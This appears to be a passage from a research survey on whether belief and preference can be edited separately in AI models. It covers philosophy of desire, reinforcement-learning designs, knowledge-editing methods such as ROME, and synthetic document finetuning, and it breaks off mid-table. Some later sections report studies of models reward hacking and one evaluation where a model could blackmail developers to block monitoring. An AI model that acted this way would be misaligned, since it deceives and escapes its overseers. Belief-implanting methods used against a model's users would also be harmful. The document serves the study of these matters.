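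Millikan gives simpler examples, such as the call a hen makes to bring her chicks to food. The call describes ("here's food now"), because it works only if there is food where she calls, and it also directs ("come here and eat"), because its function is to bring the chicks. Millikan assumes that the chick acts directly on the call, without inferring what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat. She calls such states pushmi-pullyu representations, after Doctor Dolittle's animal that faces both ways, and regards them as more primitive than beliefs and desires, which are useful only to an animal that can combine them.

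Some evidence suggests that a bee watching another bee's dance marks the nectar's location on an internal map. If the bee uses the mark only to fly there and collect nectar, Millikan counts the mark itself as a pushmi-pullyu representation, one that both describes and directs. If a researcher moved the mark, the bee would fly to the new place, and it would make no sense to ask whether the researcher had changed where the bee thinks the nectar is or where it wants to go. The question would have an answer if the bee also used the mark in other ways, such as to avoid the place when full. Millikan suspects that human intentions also have both roles, since an intention to travel tomorrow directs what a person does and informs the rest of their plans.

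Philosophers dispute how far this category extends. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if simple representations have both kinds of content, then the theory of representation that Millikan and others use implies that all representations do. Ward (2026) sets a stricter test for directive states, which must help a system achieve an outcome as conditions vary without being tied to any particular behaviour. A mark that only ever triggers one kind of flight would probably fail this test. Either way, the bee would have no separate preference about the nectar for the researcher to edit.

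### Can a desire be a belief about what is good?

David Lewis considered a more ambitious way to connect the two, the "desire-as-belief" thesis that a rational person desires something exactly as much as they believe it to be good. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, write it as

$$V(A)=P(\mathring{A})$$

where V(A) is how much the person desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(Å) is their credence that A would be good. Lewis argued that nobody can satisfy this equation and also learn from evidence in the standard way.

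He also assumes that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. V(A) must then equal the credence that A would be good, both before A is learned and after, so P(Å) = P(Å | A). Suppose Ana is wondering whether the city is building a museum (A) and whether a museum would be good (Å), and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. Both sides of the equation are then 1/2. A well-informed friend tells her, "If they aren't building it, they're making a mistake." This rules out only the case in which there is no museum and it would not have been good. The other three cases now each have a probability of 1/3, so P(Å) is 2/3 but P(Å | A) is still 1/2. Ana's desire for the museum can't equal both, although she has only ruled out a possibility. Lewis concluded that the thesis was at fault.

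*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that the added assumption is at fault. In Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used, the desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. If Ana is already certain that the city is building the museum, hearing it again is no news, so the proposition's desirability falls to that of a trivial truth. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that Lewis's argument is unsound. But *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives a separate counterexample to the simple thesis, which allows only two levels of goodness.

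Other versions hold up better against Lewis's proof. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. If Ana thinks the museum is equally likely to have a goodness of 10 or 2, she should desire it to degree 6. Hájek and Pettit suggest that what "good" means may depend on the agent's own state of mind. Å would then change as Ana's credences change, so Lewis's proof, which holds Å fixed, would no longer apply. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because without further restrictions one can nearly always find a proposition whose probability matches a given desire.

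This debate is about whether a rational agent's desires must match its beliefs about value. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* points out that this is a separate question from what desires are made of, since two distinct states could match perfectly. But if a model wanted whatever it believed to be good, convincing it that flattery is good would make it want to flatter, however precisely the edit targeted that belief. Convincing it that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would have no such effect. Some beliefs may therefore be much easier than others to edit without changing preferences.

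### Interpreting the whole agent

According to interpretationism, having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that make sense in terms of them. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who works out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. Daniel Dennett called explaining a system's behaviour by its beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". The view's best support is that people predict each other well by attributing beliefs and desires, even though most know nothing about how brains store either. If neuroscientists found that brains have no separate places for beliefs and desires, few people would conclude that humans have no desires.

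For an interpretationist, a belief edit is clean if the best interpretation of the whole agent changes only in its beliefs. Whether the edit is clean doesn't depend on whether it changes one neuron or every weight. But many interpretations may fit the same behaviour, and an interpretationist who allows only behaviour as evidence may have to accept that there is sometimes no fact about which one is right.

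Lewis allowed more evidence. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means, as Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Chalmers proposes the same task for AI, where the interpreter starts with a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus any relevant facts about its environment. Most of this information is available in practice, unlike the facts about Karl's brain.

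### Reading attitudes from inside a network

Chalmers's goal is "thought logging", a system that lists what an AI believes and aims at as it runs. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log must identify whole propositions rather than just active concepts, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the network represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It must also show whether the system believes a proposition or has it as a goal, because believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal.

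Existing methods are better at finding beliefs than goals. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers trained a network on moves in the board game Othello, then trained probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations so that a probe read a white tile instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence for something like a belief about the tile. But the researchers had to know the true state of the board to train the probes, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals without independent knowledge of the network's goals.

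Labels can also mislead. Researchers found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters its user, and named it "sycophancy". As Chalmers points out, a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone the goal of being sycophantic. The feature might reflect a habit that involves no particular belief or desire.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to starting with a model's internals. Someone can accept a claim, meaning treat it as good enough to act on, without believing it. An engineer writing an evacuation plan might accept that a dam will fail while thinking that it probably won't. Acceptance guides action and fits with the engineer's other assumptions, so a representation of it could pass many of the usual tests for belief. But acceptance varies with what is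 at stake, while belief follows the evidence and stays much the same across contexts. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can detect this difference. They make a similar point about desire, which philosophers associate with pleasure, attention and judgements of goodness as well as with action. They suggest that even perfect access to a network's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out whether it desires anything.

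They illustrate their alternative with research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through electric fields. Early experiments exposed the whole fish to an electrical signal. Scientists realised only after watching the fish hunt that such broad signals were mainly for communication, and that prey produced narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

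This objection works against a researcher who calls something a belief just because a probe can read it. It is less damaging to the Othello experiment, which checked what the network did after the change. Watching behaviour also can't replace looking inside, since even a complete record of behaviour would be the same if the goal and the planner were both reversed. In the fish research, scientists used behaviour to work out which mechanism to look for, but they still had to find it. Friedman and Duede accept that interpretability research can contribute, though they expect it to provide the smaller part of the explanation.

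Both sides in this dispute can accept that a system may have beliefs and desires without having separate parts for them. Chalmers explicitly accepts this, and expects only that a system with both will tend to do what it believes will bring about what it desires. In the forthcoming chapter *Desire in AI*, Butlin weighs arguments for and against attributing desires to various AI systems. One consideration is that many of these systems learn by reinforcement, and similar forms of learning are associated with desire in humans and animals. But reinforcement learning can produce agents with very different internal structures.

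### Two routes and three designs

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. Route A leads through a corridor to room 1, worth 10 to the agent, and route B leads through another corridor to room 2, worth 5. An agent that has learned its way around will take route A, but several different kinds of stored information could produce that choice.

A planner stores where each step leads and what each room is worth. It chooses by tracing each route to its end and comparing the rooms. A cached-value learner stores only the total reward it expects after each action, Q(A) = 10 and Q(B) = 5. It learns these numbers by trial and error, moving each one towards the reward that follows, and keeps no record of which room a route leads to.

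Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a design that lies between these two. It represents each step by a list of features φ and assumes that the reward for a step is φ·w, where the weights w give the worth of each feature. Since w is the same at every step, it can be moved outside the expected total:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^\pi\big[\phi_1+\gamma\phi_2+\gamma^2\phi_3+\dots\big]\cdot w=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

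Here γ discounts later rewards and π is the agent's policy. The successor features ψ measure how much of each feature the agent expects to encounter if it takes action a in state s and then follows π. If the features are "in room 1" and "in room 2" and there is no discounting, then ψ(A) = (1, 0), ψ(B) = (0, 1) and w = (10, 5). The values are again 10 and 5.

Now room 2 becomes worth 20. Someone puts the agent in room 2, where it discovers this without walking route B again. Alternatively, the rooms keep their original values but swap places, and the agent finds this out by standing at the far end of each corridor. In both cases, it should now take route B.

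| Design | What it stores | Choice when room 2 becomes worth 20 | Choice when the routes swap destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Where each step leads, and what each room is worth | B (correct) | B (correct) |
| Cached-value learner | Q(A) = 10, Q(B) = 5 | A (wrong) | A (wrong) |
| Successor features | ψ and w | B (correct) | A (wrong) |

The planner replaces one fact and works out both routes again. The cached-value learner can change only Q(A) and Q(B), and it will correct those only by walking the routes. The agent with successor features changes the second weight from 5 to 20, so Q(B) becomes 20 at once. But when the rooms swap, it learns only what lies ahead from the end of each corridor. Its forecast at the junction still has route A ending in room 1, because that forecast covers the whole journey in one step and doesn't record the corridor in between. If someone told it at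 the junction that route A now ended in room 2, it could correct ψ(A) directly.

In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in simulated mazes. An agent that learned a successor representation, a version of ψ that counts expected visits to each location, immediately found the shortest path to a newly placed reward. But when a barrier blocked its usual path, it still headed for the barrier, and no setting of its parameters could prevent this. Psychologists have long used similar changes to rewards and paths to study how animals and people plan.

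In the planner, an editor can change what room 2 is worth without changing where the routes lead, or the reverse. In the cached-value learner, an editor can't make these changes separately. Raising Q(B) from 5 to 20 could amount to giving the agent a belief that route B leads somewhere better or a stronger liking for room 2, and even someone with complete access to its internals would find no reason to prefer either description.

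Butlin's earlier paper *Directive Content* asks what makes a representation an instruction to perform an action rather than a description of the action's value. Q(A) could be either. Like a belief, it falls when route A brings less reward than expected, but it also makes the agent take route A. A Humean can reply that Q(A) is just a belief about future reward, and that the agent's desire for reward lies in its rule of picking the highest number. But every learner of this kind has the same rule, so editing it could not make the agent prefer room 2 to room 1 in particular.

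Successor features only partly separate beliefs (in ψ) from preferences (in w). Barreto and colleagues say that ψ decouples the environment's dynamics from its rewards, so that when one changes, only the relevant part needs relearning. But they also mention that a weight may reflect how available something is as well as how desirable. Suppose food is worth 10 and room 2 has it half the time, so the room is worth 5. If the supply becomes reliable, the weight on "in room 2" rises to 10, although the agent likes food no more than it did. The division also depends on the choice of features. Reward itself can be a feature, with a weight of 1, and then everything the agent values is built into ψ.

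ψ also carries the agent's old preferences, because it forecasts what the agent itself will do. Suppose the corridor on route B ends in a fork, with room 2 on one side and a worthless room 3 on the other. The agent has always turned into room 2, so ψ for route B assigns room 3 zero probability. If room 3 then becomes worth 20 and the agent updates its weight for room 3, Q(B) is still 5, and the agent takes route A.

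Russek and colleagues simulated this kind of failure too. Their second version stored individual steps and recalculated its forecasts before every choice, so it could handle barriers. But its forecasts were still based on its past behavior, so it missed a larger reward that required a new path. A third version could find the new path after replaying 10,000 remembered steps and computing the best next action each time. Barreto and colleagues instead keep forecasts for several policies and use whichever policy has the highest predicted reward. That would solve the fork if one of the stored policies turned into room 3.

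Engineers can also build the separation into an agent. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that learns the dynamics of its environment separately from the reward, so that it can reuse one when the other changes.

### Preferences written as probabilities

In some theories, beliefs and preferences are the same kind of mathematical object. Control as inference treats choosing an action as a probability problem. The agent supposes that it will succeed, treats success as more likely where reward is higher, and infers which action it probably took. If the probability of success is proportional to e^(0.2 × reward), the probabilities for room 1 and room 2 are in the ratio e² to e, or about 7.4 to 2.7. If the agent starts with no tendency towards either route, it infers route A with a probability of 0.73.

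An agent that valued the rooms equally but started with a 0.73 tendency to take route A would reach the same answer. The calculation multiplies the starting probability by the probability of success, so a factor can move from one to the other without changing the product, just as it can between credences and utilities. The first agent prefers room 1, while the second only has a habit of taking route A. Swapping the rooms would tell them apart, as in the lever example.

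Active inference, a theory of how brains work, takes this further by describing perception and action as two ways to reduce the mismatch between what an organism predicts and what it senses. The organism can revise a prediction to fit the world, or act to make the prediction come true. In this theory, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry. According to *Hierarchical Active Inference*, the value of an outcome corresponds to the logarithm of its prior probability, so the theory needs no separate representation of value.

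*A formal model of interpersonal inference* gives a formula for turning rewards r into such a prior:

$$P(s)=\frac{e^{\beta r(s)}}{\sum_{s'}e^{\beta r(s')}}$$

The larger β is, the more probability the agent's prior puts on the best outcome. With β = 0.2, the agent at the junction has a prior probability of 0.73 of ending up in room 1 and 0.27 of ending up in room 2. It also has beliefs about where the routes lead. If it is certain that route A leads to room 1 and route B to room 2, it takes route A because that matches its prior better. If room 2 becomes worth 20, the prior for room 2 rises to 0.88 and the agent switches to route B. It also switches if the rooms swap and it updates its beliefs about the routes. If it keeps both distributions and can change either one, it passes the same tests as the planner.

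Both are probabilities, so something else must make one a preference and the other a belief. The obvious candidate is how they respond to evidence, which is Smith's distinction applied to two sets of probabilities. If the agent keeps ending up in room 2 after taking route A, it should revise its belief about route A. If it revised its prior over rooms in the same way, it would come to prefer wherever it happened to end up, and a starving animal would learn to expect starvation and stop looking for food. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* suggests that priors linked to survival are probably hardwired for this reason, while more circumstantial goals may change.

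Some defenders of active inference have written that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, think this can't be true throughout the brain. Suppose your hand is by your side and you want to pick up a mug. For the prediction "my hand is on the mug" to cause movement, the brain must give it a lot of weight and give little to sensory evidence that your hand is elsewhere. But people do sense where their hands are while reaching, and correct the movement if something disturbs it, so one state can't represent both where the hand is and where it should be. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not separate beliefs from desires, as long as others do. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, still argues that the distinction is unnecessary and that desire can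 be understood as a layered form of inference. Even if that is right about brains, someone editing a model would still need to know which inferences respond to evidence and which set goals.

### What training requires

A neural network could implement any of these designs. Training adjusts weights to improve the network's outputs, so it may not favour a design that keeps beliefs and preferences apart. If the rooms never moved and their values never changed, a network that stored only two numbers would do as well as a planner, and training would not favour the planner. If the routes and values often changed independently, and the network had to respond immediately, storing two numbers would no longer be enough. Even then, the network might learn to handle only the kinds of change it had met.

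A network could also use more than one design at once. Russek and colleagues describe a long-standing hypothesis that the brain runs a planner and a cached-value system side by side, and that the two compete to control behaviour. In such a network, editing what the planner valued would change the network's deliberate choices but not its habits, so whether the edit looked successful would depend on which system controlled behaviour during the test. Similarly, a language model might have a separate, editable belief about where the Eiffel Tower is, but no separate belief or preference behind its habit of agreeing with users.

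## Do knowledge-editing methods change what a model believes?

Research on knowledge editing began with simple facts, such as the location of a landmark. Some methods find the weights that seem to hold a fact and overwrite them. Others train the model on thousands of documents in which the new fact is true. Both can change the model's answer, but a belief should also guide what the model infers and does.

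### Overwriting a single fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which most later work of this kind builds on. Meng and colleagues developed it on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model that is tiny by current standards. They began with activation patching on 1,000 factual statements. Adding noise to the subject's name cut the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the output of the middle feedforward sublayers, which process one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring attention, which moves information between tokens, recovered only 1.6 points there. They inferred that the middle feedforward sublayers store facts about the subject.

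ROME treats one weight matrix W in such a sublayer as a lookup table. A vector k that represents the subject serves as the key, and the product Wk is the value, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME makes three calculations:

1. It finds the key k\* by averaging the activations that reach W at the end of "Space Needle", over texts with different random openings.
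2. It searches for a value v\* that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris". The search penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower.
3. It changes W so that k\* now produces v\*:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here C summarises how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and it shapes the update to disturb other facts as little as possible. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key, the output moves in the same direction by an amount that depends on how much that key overlaps with k\*. If C is the identity matrix and k\* is (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change. Changing the Space Needle's location to Paris can therefore also shift the outputs for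 similar subjects partway towards Paris.

On a standard set of 10,000 facts, ROME raised the rate of desired answers from 22.2% to 99.8%. Its successors include MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, and AlphaEdit, which restricts the update further to protect other knowledge.

ROME's update changes how a model completes a phrase, whether the completion expresses a belief or a valuation. Nothing in the update formula refers to truth. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements, using the last token of a phrase describing an action instead of the usual last token of the subject.

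### Signs that the edits are shallow

If ROME works by overwriting the place where a fact is stored, it should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already got right. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, its default, and more than 96% at every other layer they tested except the last.

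At layer 6, editing success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with how strongly tracing located the fact there, and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

An edit may change a model's answer without erasing the old fact, because every layer adds to the same residual stream and a large enough addition in one layer can outweigh a fact stored in another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that Xie and colleagues found carefully written prompts can make edited models revert to their original knowledge. Similarly, an edit that changes a model's apparent preferences doesn't show that the edited weights held those preferences.

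Liu and colleagues tested nine recent editing methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Edited models then tended to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but they also gave "English" after "is not". Even an edit stating that her mother tongue was not English made them answer "English". All nine methods failed on negated queries, and all did much worse when the models were asked whether the new fact was true or false.

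Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits link a name to a word, largely regardless of the rest of the sentence. Testing with negation alone could be misleading, since a model might complete "is not" badly even for facts it learned in ordinary training, but the true-or-false questions don't have this weakness. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied ordinary question-answering standards to questions that models had previously got wrong, and also found that the usual tests overstate success.

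### Which other beliefs should change?

If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France, and a visitor will need euros. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. Edited models often miss them and fail questions that require a second step of reasoning.

It can also be hard to say what the consequences of an edit should be. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber et al., 2024) lists twelve open problems. Its ideal is a Bayesian agent, which has coherent credences and revises them by the rules of probability, but even this agent's conclusions depend on what it believed before.

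Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Beforehand, it gave Obama a 0.99 chance of being American and a 0.01 chance of being Canadian, gave Trudeau the reverse, and treated their nationalities as independent. The chance that both were American was then 0.99 × 0.01, and so was the chance that both were Canadian, so the model should now give each possibility a credence of 0.5. If it had instead given Trudeau a 0.03 chance of being American and a 0.97 chance of being Canadian, it should now be about 75% confident that both are American. An evaluator can't tell which answer is right without knowing the model's earlier credences to within a couple of percentage points.

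Some edits have consequences that nobody could list. For example, if a model is edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and called it rock. Edits also usually come without a source or evidence, which a person would use to decide how much to revise. A clean belief edit has to change every credence that should change along with the target, so these problems make such an edit hard to define as well as to measure.

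To test edits against known right answers, Hase and colleagues generated noisy sentences from facts in the database Wikidata. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After an edit, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related statement should have. The language model's probabilities consistently differed from these, because the edits did not carry over properly to related beliefs.

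Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have editable beliefs at all. A model might express the beliefs of different characters in different contexts, or just store data that people have curated. It isn't obvious why finetuning on a few questions and answers would trigger whatever process a model has for revising beliefs. It is also unclear where to look for a model's degree of belief, since it can express doubt in words or in its next-token probabilities. These are good reasons to test each edit, but some edits may still change beliefs.

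### Training on documents from another world

Synthetic document finetuning gives a model much more to learn from than a single sentence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant claims such as that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences.
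2. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and then specific ideas for each type. It writes about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each, then criticises and revises them.
3. The researchers put a marker at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. They don't train the model to predict the marker. This makes the model less likely to bring up the claim where it is irrelevant.
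4. They finetune a chat model to predict the text, much as in its original training.

Models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Varied documents worked little better than paraphrases of one description when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much better when they tested its indirect consequences. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference. A notice at the top of each document saying it was synthetic and false weakened belief only in the most implausible claims. Training on chats that included an instruction to pretend the claim was true did prevent the model from believing it once the instruction was removed.

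### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They tested 24 false claims, usually implanting one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They compared synthetic documents with AlphaEdit and with the best of 20 persuasive system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the results exclude answers it found ambiguous.

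Their first test, generality, measures whether a model uses the claim in related tasks. The cake model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hotter ovens wear out. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on most claims. AlphaEdit often implanted one detail without the rest of the story.

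To test how robust the beliefs were, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that assumed the implanted claim was true, and debate a second model for four turns. Beliefs instilled by prompting often collapsed, while most of those instilled with synthetic documents survived. In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken belief, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This may mean only that such models haven't learned to question their own assumptions.

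Edits were more fragile when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when critiquing a text that stated it. It is therefore hard to assign the model a single credence in the claim. Implausible claims also needed more varied evidence. With the amount of training held fixed, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced belief in one such claim from 80% to 50%. How likely the original model was to choose the false answer to a multiple-choice question explained nearly 60% of the variation in the edits' success on most measures.

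The third test compares internal representations. The researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted claims. Whether a false claim had been implanted through prompting or synthetic documents, the probe usually classified it as true and the fact it replaced as false. But prompted beliefs had often not held up when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

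They therefore tried a harder test on a model with 8 billion weights. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims and added 20 subjects they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 to tell true statements from false ones, then tested it on the one left out. An implanted falsehood escapes detection if the probe classifies it as true.

| Type of false claim | Example | Result with synthetic documents |
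|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | All escaped detection |
| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Three of five escaped detection |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Detected |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Detected |

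The model may believe the edited facts even though the probe can detect them. The probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal a statement seems, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do.

### How far an implanted claim spreads

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* looked for ripple effects in two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. The models were trained on documents about a false claim. A probe then measured their apparent credence in the claim, in 20 statements that the claim should make more likely, and in the negations of those statements. When the false claim was that a dwarf planet had been discovered, one of the statements was that schools had updated their science curricula.

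| Implanted claim | Model | Claim itself | Consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tips for baking cakes | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Mathematical results depend on location | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
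| | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

The smaller model's credence in the consequences rose in all three cases, but its credence in unrelated control statements changed too. The larger model's credence in the controls mostly stayed the same, but its credence in the consequences rose only for the claim about mathematics. A Bayesian agent would have changed its credence in the consequences but not in the controls.

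After the training, the probe also separated simple truths from falsehoods less clearly. In the larger model, the gap between its average scores for truths and falsehoods fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations barely changed the gap, but training on a set of maths problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content may not be the only cause.

The probe's scores aren't quite credences either, because credences in a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Before training, the smaller model's average scores for the dwarf planet's consequences and their negations added up to 1.20. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, found a similar weakness in large models. Their probes tracked truth well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour, but coherence was only moderate.

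Models can also bring up implanted claims where they aren't relevant. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents about the approval of the drug Relyvrio, and it sometimes mentioned the drug in answers to unrelated questions about health policy. Someone who saw only those answers might think the model wanted to promote the drug. The marker and the added web pages reduced such mentions but didn't eliminate them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduces the bias towards the claim in a model's activations.

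Training on political material can affect a model more broadly than its answers to direct questions suggest. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their views shifted less on questions further from the training topics, but the training still affected their behavior in later tasks.

### Can a model pass without believing?

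A model could act as if a claim were true because it believes the claim or because it is playing along. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking an implanted belief requires essentially the same methods as checking any other belief. Implanting a belief with synthetic documents therefore doesn't give researchers a model whose beliefs they know for certain.

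Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show how a measure of belief can become uninformative. They finetuned an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about many false claims, with each document's claim in a tagged part of the prompt, and then put new claims in that part of the prompt. Their "belief rate" was the share of responses that acted on the claim without attributing it to the prompt. On simple questions, this rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000.

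Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt. The belief rate rose further, and on some tests it matched that of models trained on documents about a single claim. But the reward may have taught the model only to stop mentioning the prompt, so they also used a tool called the Jacobian lens to translate activations from the middle layers into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far less often than when the original model read the same claims, which suggests that the trained model wasn't internally rejecting them. They don't claim to have changed the model's beliefs about its own situation, which is the kind of belief researchers would need to change to hide an evaluation from it.

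They also found that models trained on documents about a single false claim became much worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on three common benchmarks of ability hardly changed. The model given its claims in the prompt kept most of this ability to tell real from invented.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a task to score well without doing it properly, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. The model endorsed the claim when they asked it directly, applied it in related tasks and defended it in debate.

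The researchers then trained the model on coding problems that taught it to reward hack. Models that learn this often start misbehaving in other ways, but saying in the prompt during training that hacking is acceptable can prevent it. If the documents had instilled the belief that hacking is acceptable, they should have helped too. Instead, the model's misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

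Training a model on synthetic documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics made it give more consequentialist answers once it had learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They used only one model and one set of coding problems, but their results show that a belief can pass the usual tests of how deeply a model holds it without affecting later learning as expected.

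### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests infer beliefs from behaviour on the assumption that the model's preferences haven't changed. Setting a smart oven to 450°F is evidence of a false belief only if the model still wants the cake to turn out well. A model that refuses to back down in a debate may be confident of its claim, or it may have become more eager to win arguments. The probes and the Jacobian lens avoid some of this ambiguity, but they measure signs of truth and falsity, not what the model values.

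Few of these studies measured preferences before and after the edit, so even when a belief is deeply implanted, the edit may also have changed what the model wants. There is some reason for concern, because Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents that merely discuss a model's tendency to reward hack can make it reward hack more or less often.

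Jose and Stastny came closer to a direct check by testing for misconduct after training on the documents but before teaching the model to hack. Misconduct did not increase in two of their three evaluations. It became more common in the third, where the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from introducing a system to monitor it. Diluting the documents with other text did not remove the effect. The documents may have made the model care more about avoiding oversight, or they may have changed its beliefs about what conduct was acceptable. The tests of belief depth, which the model had passed, could not distinguish between these explanations.

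## Does training on facts change preferences, and the reverse?

Training on documents can change a model's conduct for at least three reasons. Suppose a model becomes rude after training on documents stating that AI models are usually rude and that graders, the systems that score a model's outputs during training, reward rude answers. The model may have already wanted high scores and now believe that rudeness earns them, in which case only its beliefs have changed. It may have come to prefer rudeness. Or it may be imitating the conduct in the documents, because it now predicts that a model like itself would be rude. Training it on further documents would help distinguish these explanations.

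| Why the model became rude | If new documents say graders punish rudeness | If new documents say AI models are polite |
|---|---|---|
| New belief, old preference for high scores | Becomes polite | Stays rude |
| New preference for rudeness | Stays rude | Stays rude |
| Imitation | Stays rude | Becomes polite |

A real model could combine all three. Experiments have mostly changed both kinds of claim together, or only the claims about what graders reward.

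### Documents that describe conduct

In early 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic generated two sets of documents about the company's model, Claude. In one set Claude reward hacks whenever it can, and in the other it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it. The researchers trained several models on one set or the other, before any training as assistants, and then gave them tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults.

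| Share of responses | Before | After "never hacks" documents | After "always hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
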